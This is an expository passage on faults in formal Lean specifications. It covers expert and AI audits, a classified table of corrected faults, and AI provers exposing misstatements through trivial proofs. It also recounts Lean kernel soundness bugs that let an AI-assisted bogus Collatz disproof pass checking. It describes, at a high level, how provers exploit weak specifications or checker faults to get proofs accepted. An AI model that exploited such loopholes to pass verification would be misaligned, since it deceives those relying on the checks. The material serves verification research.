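miniF2F's statements may have had less checking than the most careful projects provide. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, spent ten months writing Lean statements of the main results of 50 research papers. Mathematicians experienced in Lean then reviewed each one in depth, looking for missing hypotheses and mishandled edge cases. After that, the team had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol audit the statements. The models exposed mistakes in 11 of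 the 50, or 22%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 35%.

In another seven papers, the audit found that the published theorem was false as literally stated, usually because it omitted a trivial assumption. One theorem gives an upper bound that contains the logarithm of a number ℓ. If ℓ is 1, the logarithm and the bound are both 0, but the quantity being bounded is always positive. Expert readers would assume that ℓ is at least 2.

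The largest record of such faults comes from Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures, a public collection of 7,559 Lean statements, 1,642 of which are open research problems. People with relevant expertise review every contribution. Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Conjectures*, classify 291 faults that contributors have corrected:

| Kind of fault | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
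| The translation misrepresents the source | 140 | A hypothesis in the source is missing from the Lean version |
| A Lean definition behaves unexpectedly | 103 | Lean's natural numbers include 0 |
| The source relies on an unstated convention | 23 | The source means only sufficiently large numbers |
| The literature misreports the problem | 15 | A later paper changes "at most" to "exactly" |
| Lean groups the symbols unexpectedly | 9 | A bracket is in the wrong place |
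| The source itself is mathematically wrong | 1 | A missing upper bound makes the problem trivial |

The second kind is easy to overlook because the Lean text can match the English word for word. One definition was meant to cover polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of the variable, and those above its degree are 0. Since 0 is even, no polynomial met the definition.

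### AI provers as accidental attackers

Contributors found many of these faults because an AI prover had settled a supposedly hard problem suspiciously easily. A prover succeeds if Lean accepts its proof, however uninteresting. If a misstatement allows an easy proof or disproof, it is usually far shorter than a research-level argument, so a capable prover is likely to find it first, even without being told to look for faults. Firsching and colleagues regularly run AlphaProof, a DeepMind prover, on the collection and report that its proofs and disproofs mainly reveal misstatements.

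The one mathematical error in the table, in Erdős problem 728, shows how such a shortcut can arise. The problem asks for whole numbers *a*, *b* and *n* such that *a*! × *b*! divides *n*! × (*a* + *b* − *n*)!, with *a* and *b* each more than a given fraction of *n*, and *a* + *b* exceeding *n* by more than a multiple of log *n*. If *b* equals *n*, both products are *n*! × *a*!, so the division always works, however large *a* is. The corrected statement also puts an upper limit on *a* + *b*, which rules this out when *n* is large. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how the AI prover Aristotle resolved the problem that January, working from a response by GPT-5.2 Pro.

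Disproofs can also reveal faults in a specification. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) ran a prover on 236 targets that Formal Conjectures listed as open. The prover settled eight of them and exposed several misstatements by finding short disproofs. One misstatement was a version of the Poincaré conjecture that lacked a hypothesis.

Unlike a search for degenerate implementations, a prover can expose a statement that is too strong. Experimenters could do the same for programs by asking the generator to prove that no program satisfies the specification. For a function that must return the largest number in a list, such a proof would reveal that the specification didn't exclude the empty list.

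A prover can succeed without revealing a fault in the specification. The formal version of Erdős problem 124 originally contained an unintended extra hypothesis, which made it weaker than the real problem. The prover Aristotle proved the formal version without using that hypothesis, and nothing in its search favored proofs that did use it.

A failed attempt suggests that a statement has no easy proof or disproof, which is weaker than showing that it is faithful. An audit by Firsching and colleagues gives some idea of the difference. They checked 100 statements, half of them research results and the rest simpler supporting material, and found at least 14 unfaithful:

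- seven were slightly different problems of at least equal difficulty;
- four had no proof as written;
- three were weaker than intended, and at most two of these had a trivial proof.

Suppose a prover would expose all four unprovable statements and two trivial ones, but none of the other eight unfaithful statements. It would then find no fault in 94 of the 100 statements, of which 86 are faithful. Finding no fault would raise the probability that a statement is faithful from 86% to 91.5%, a likelihood ratio of only 1.75.

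AlphaProof attempted all 100 statements in ten runs at each of two levels of effort and disproved none, including the four that cannot be proved. One likely reason is that the developers had already been running AlphaProof on the collection and correcting the faults it exposed. The faults that remained would tend to be ones it had missed, though stronger provers might do better.

As provers improve, their successes become harder to interpret. When provers could not solve open problems, a quick proof of one almost always meant that the formal statement was wrong. Now that they can, someone has to reread the statement after each success, as Firsching and colleagues require.

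### When the checker is at fault

Another possible explanation for a surprising proof is that the checker should have rejected it. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", produced with AI assistance, that Lean accepted.

skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes at length from an account by Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean. The fault was in the *kernel*, the core program that checks every proof. Lean lets users define new types of data in terms of other types, and in certain nested definitions the kernel failed to check a parameter that the data itself never used. An invalid expression in that position could make Lean accept a proof of "false", from which any statement follows. Lean's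 usual input system would have caught the expression, so the proof had to send its definition to the kernel directly. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small example and reported it. The developers posted a fix an hour later.

The false disproof had also passed an older version of *nanoda*, an independent checker written in another programming language. nanoda's fault was a different one, which its developers had fixed about a week earlier, and the proof exploited both faults. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda fault. The release notes from Lean (2026) advise anyone who checks possibly malicious proofs to update both programs.

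The fault in the checker allowed a proof of any statement, so correcting the statement of the Collatz conjecture would not have helped. A weak specification is a different problem, because any correct checker will accept a program that exploits it.

Running the program can help distinguish the two cases. Suppose a sorting program has passed verification but returns [2] for the input [3, 1, 3]. If the specification requires only ascending order, it accepts this output, so the specification is at fault. If it also requires each number to occur as often in the output as in the input, it rejects [2], and the fault must be in the verification tools or in whatever turned the verified code into a running program.

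A search for faults in a specification provides no evidence about faults in the proof checker, or vice versa. Bai and colleagues told their attacker not to use tricks with Lean itself, which was sensible for testing specifications but meant that its failures were no evidence about Lean. Similarly, a team could examine Lean's kernel for months without learning that a sorting specification accepts the empty list. An attacker that may exploit either kind of fault tests for both, but the experimenters then have to work out which kind produced each success. If they mistake a checker fault for a weak specification, they may add conditions to a specification that was already adequate.

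AI has also made checker faults easier to find. According to Lean's release notes of 22 July, Patrick Hulin discovered another kernel fault with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Unlike the fault behind the Collatz disproof, it did not affect the recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bogus proof that appeared to pass because of a fault outside the kernel, in a function that extracts part of a text. The security firm found the fault while testing a new method of code review with GPT-5.6.

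### Using the record to set a prior

These audits give a rough prior probability that a specification is adequate. After expert review, 78% of Browning and colleagues' statements had no known mistake in the formalisation. For the Formal Conjectures sample, the figure was at most 86%. The 80% prior in the earlier examples is therefore reasonable for careful work on difficult material.

The share of specifications found faulty was about 5% in the AUXSPEC study and about half in the audit of CLEVER, so no single rate applies to all collections. The collections differ in difficulty, and auditors disagree about what counts as a fault. Research mathematics also depends on definitions that many ordinary programs never need, so the error rate for its specifications may not apply to the specification of a sorting function.

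The record is more useful for deciding what to look for. The faults in Formal Conjectures suggest testing zero and other boundary values, comparing each hypothesis with the source, and checking that at least one object satisfies every new definition. They also suggest how to divide a prior among kinds of fault. In the audit of 100 statements, only 3 of the 14 unfaithful ones were weaker than intended. If program specifications had a similar mix of faults, a search for degenerate implementations could not find most of them.

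All these rates are minimums, because they count only the faults that have been found. If Browning and colleagues had stopped after the human review, they would have known of no mistakes in their statements. They have found none since releasing the dataset, and by October 2026 other teams had submitted accepted proofs of 40 of the 50 theorems. Unless the checker is faulty, those 40 statements are true, but some could still be weaker than the theorems in the papers.

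The number of corrections also doesn't give an error rate, because a correction may cover several statements or be one of several needed for the same statement. Browning and colleagues count 511 merged corrections in Formal Conjectures by October 2026, against 3,604 formalised statements, whereas Firsching and colleagues classify 291 corrected faults.

Researchers also can't calculate a detection rate from corrections alone. The 291 faults could be 90% of the total, which would leave about 32 undiscovered, or 30%, which would leave about 680. To tell which, researchers would need to know how often a search examined a faulty statement and found nothing. Projects record the corrections that follow successful attacks but rarely record failed attacks.

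Moalla and colleagues' experiment comes closer than most, because they report how many targets the prover attempted. Mathematicians could randomly sample the targets it neither proved nor disproved, and compare each formal statement with its source. They could then use the number of misstatements in the sample to estimate how many the prover had missed.
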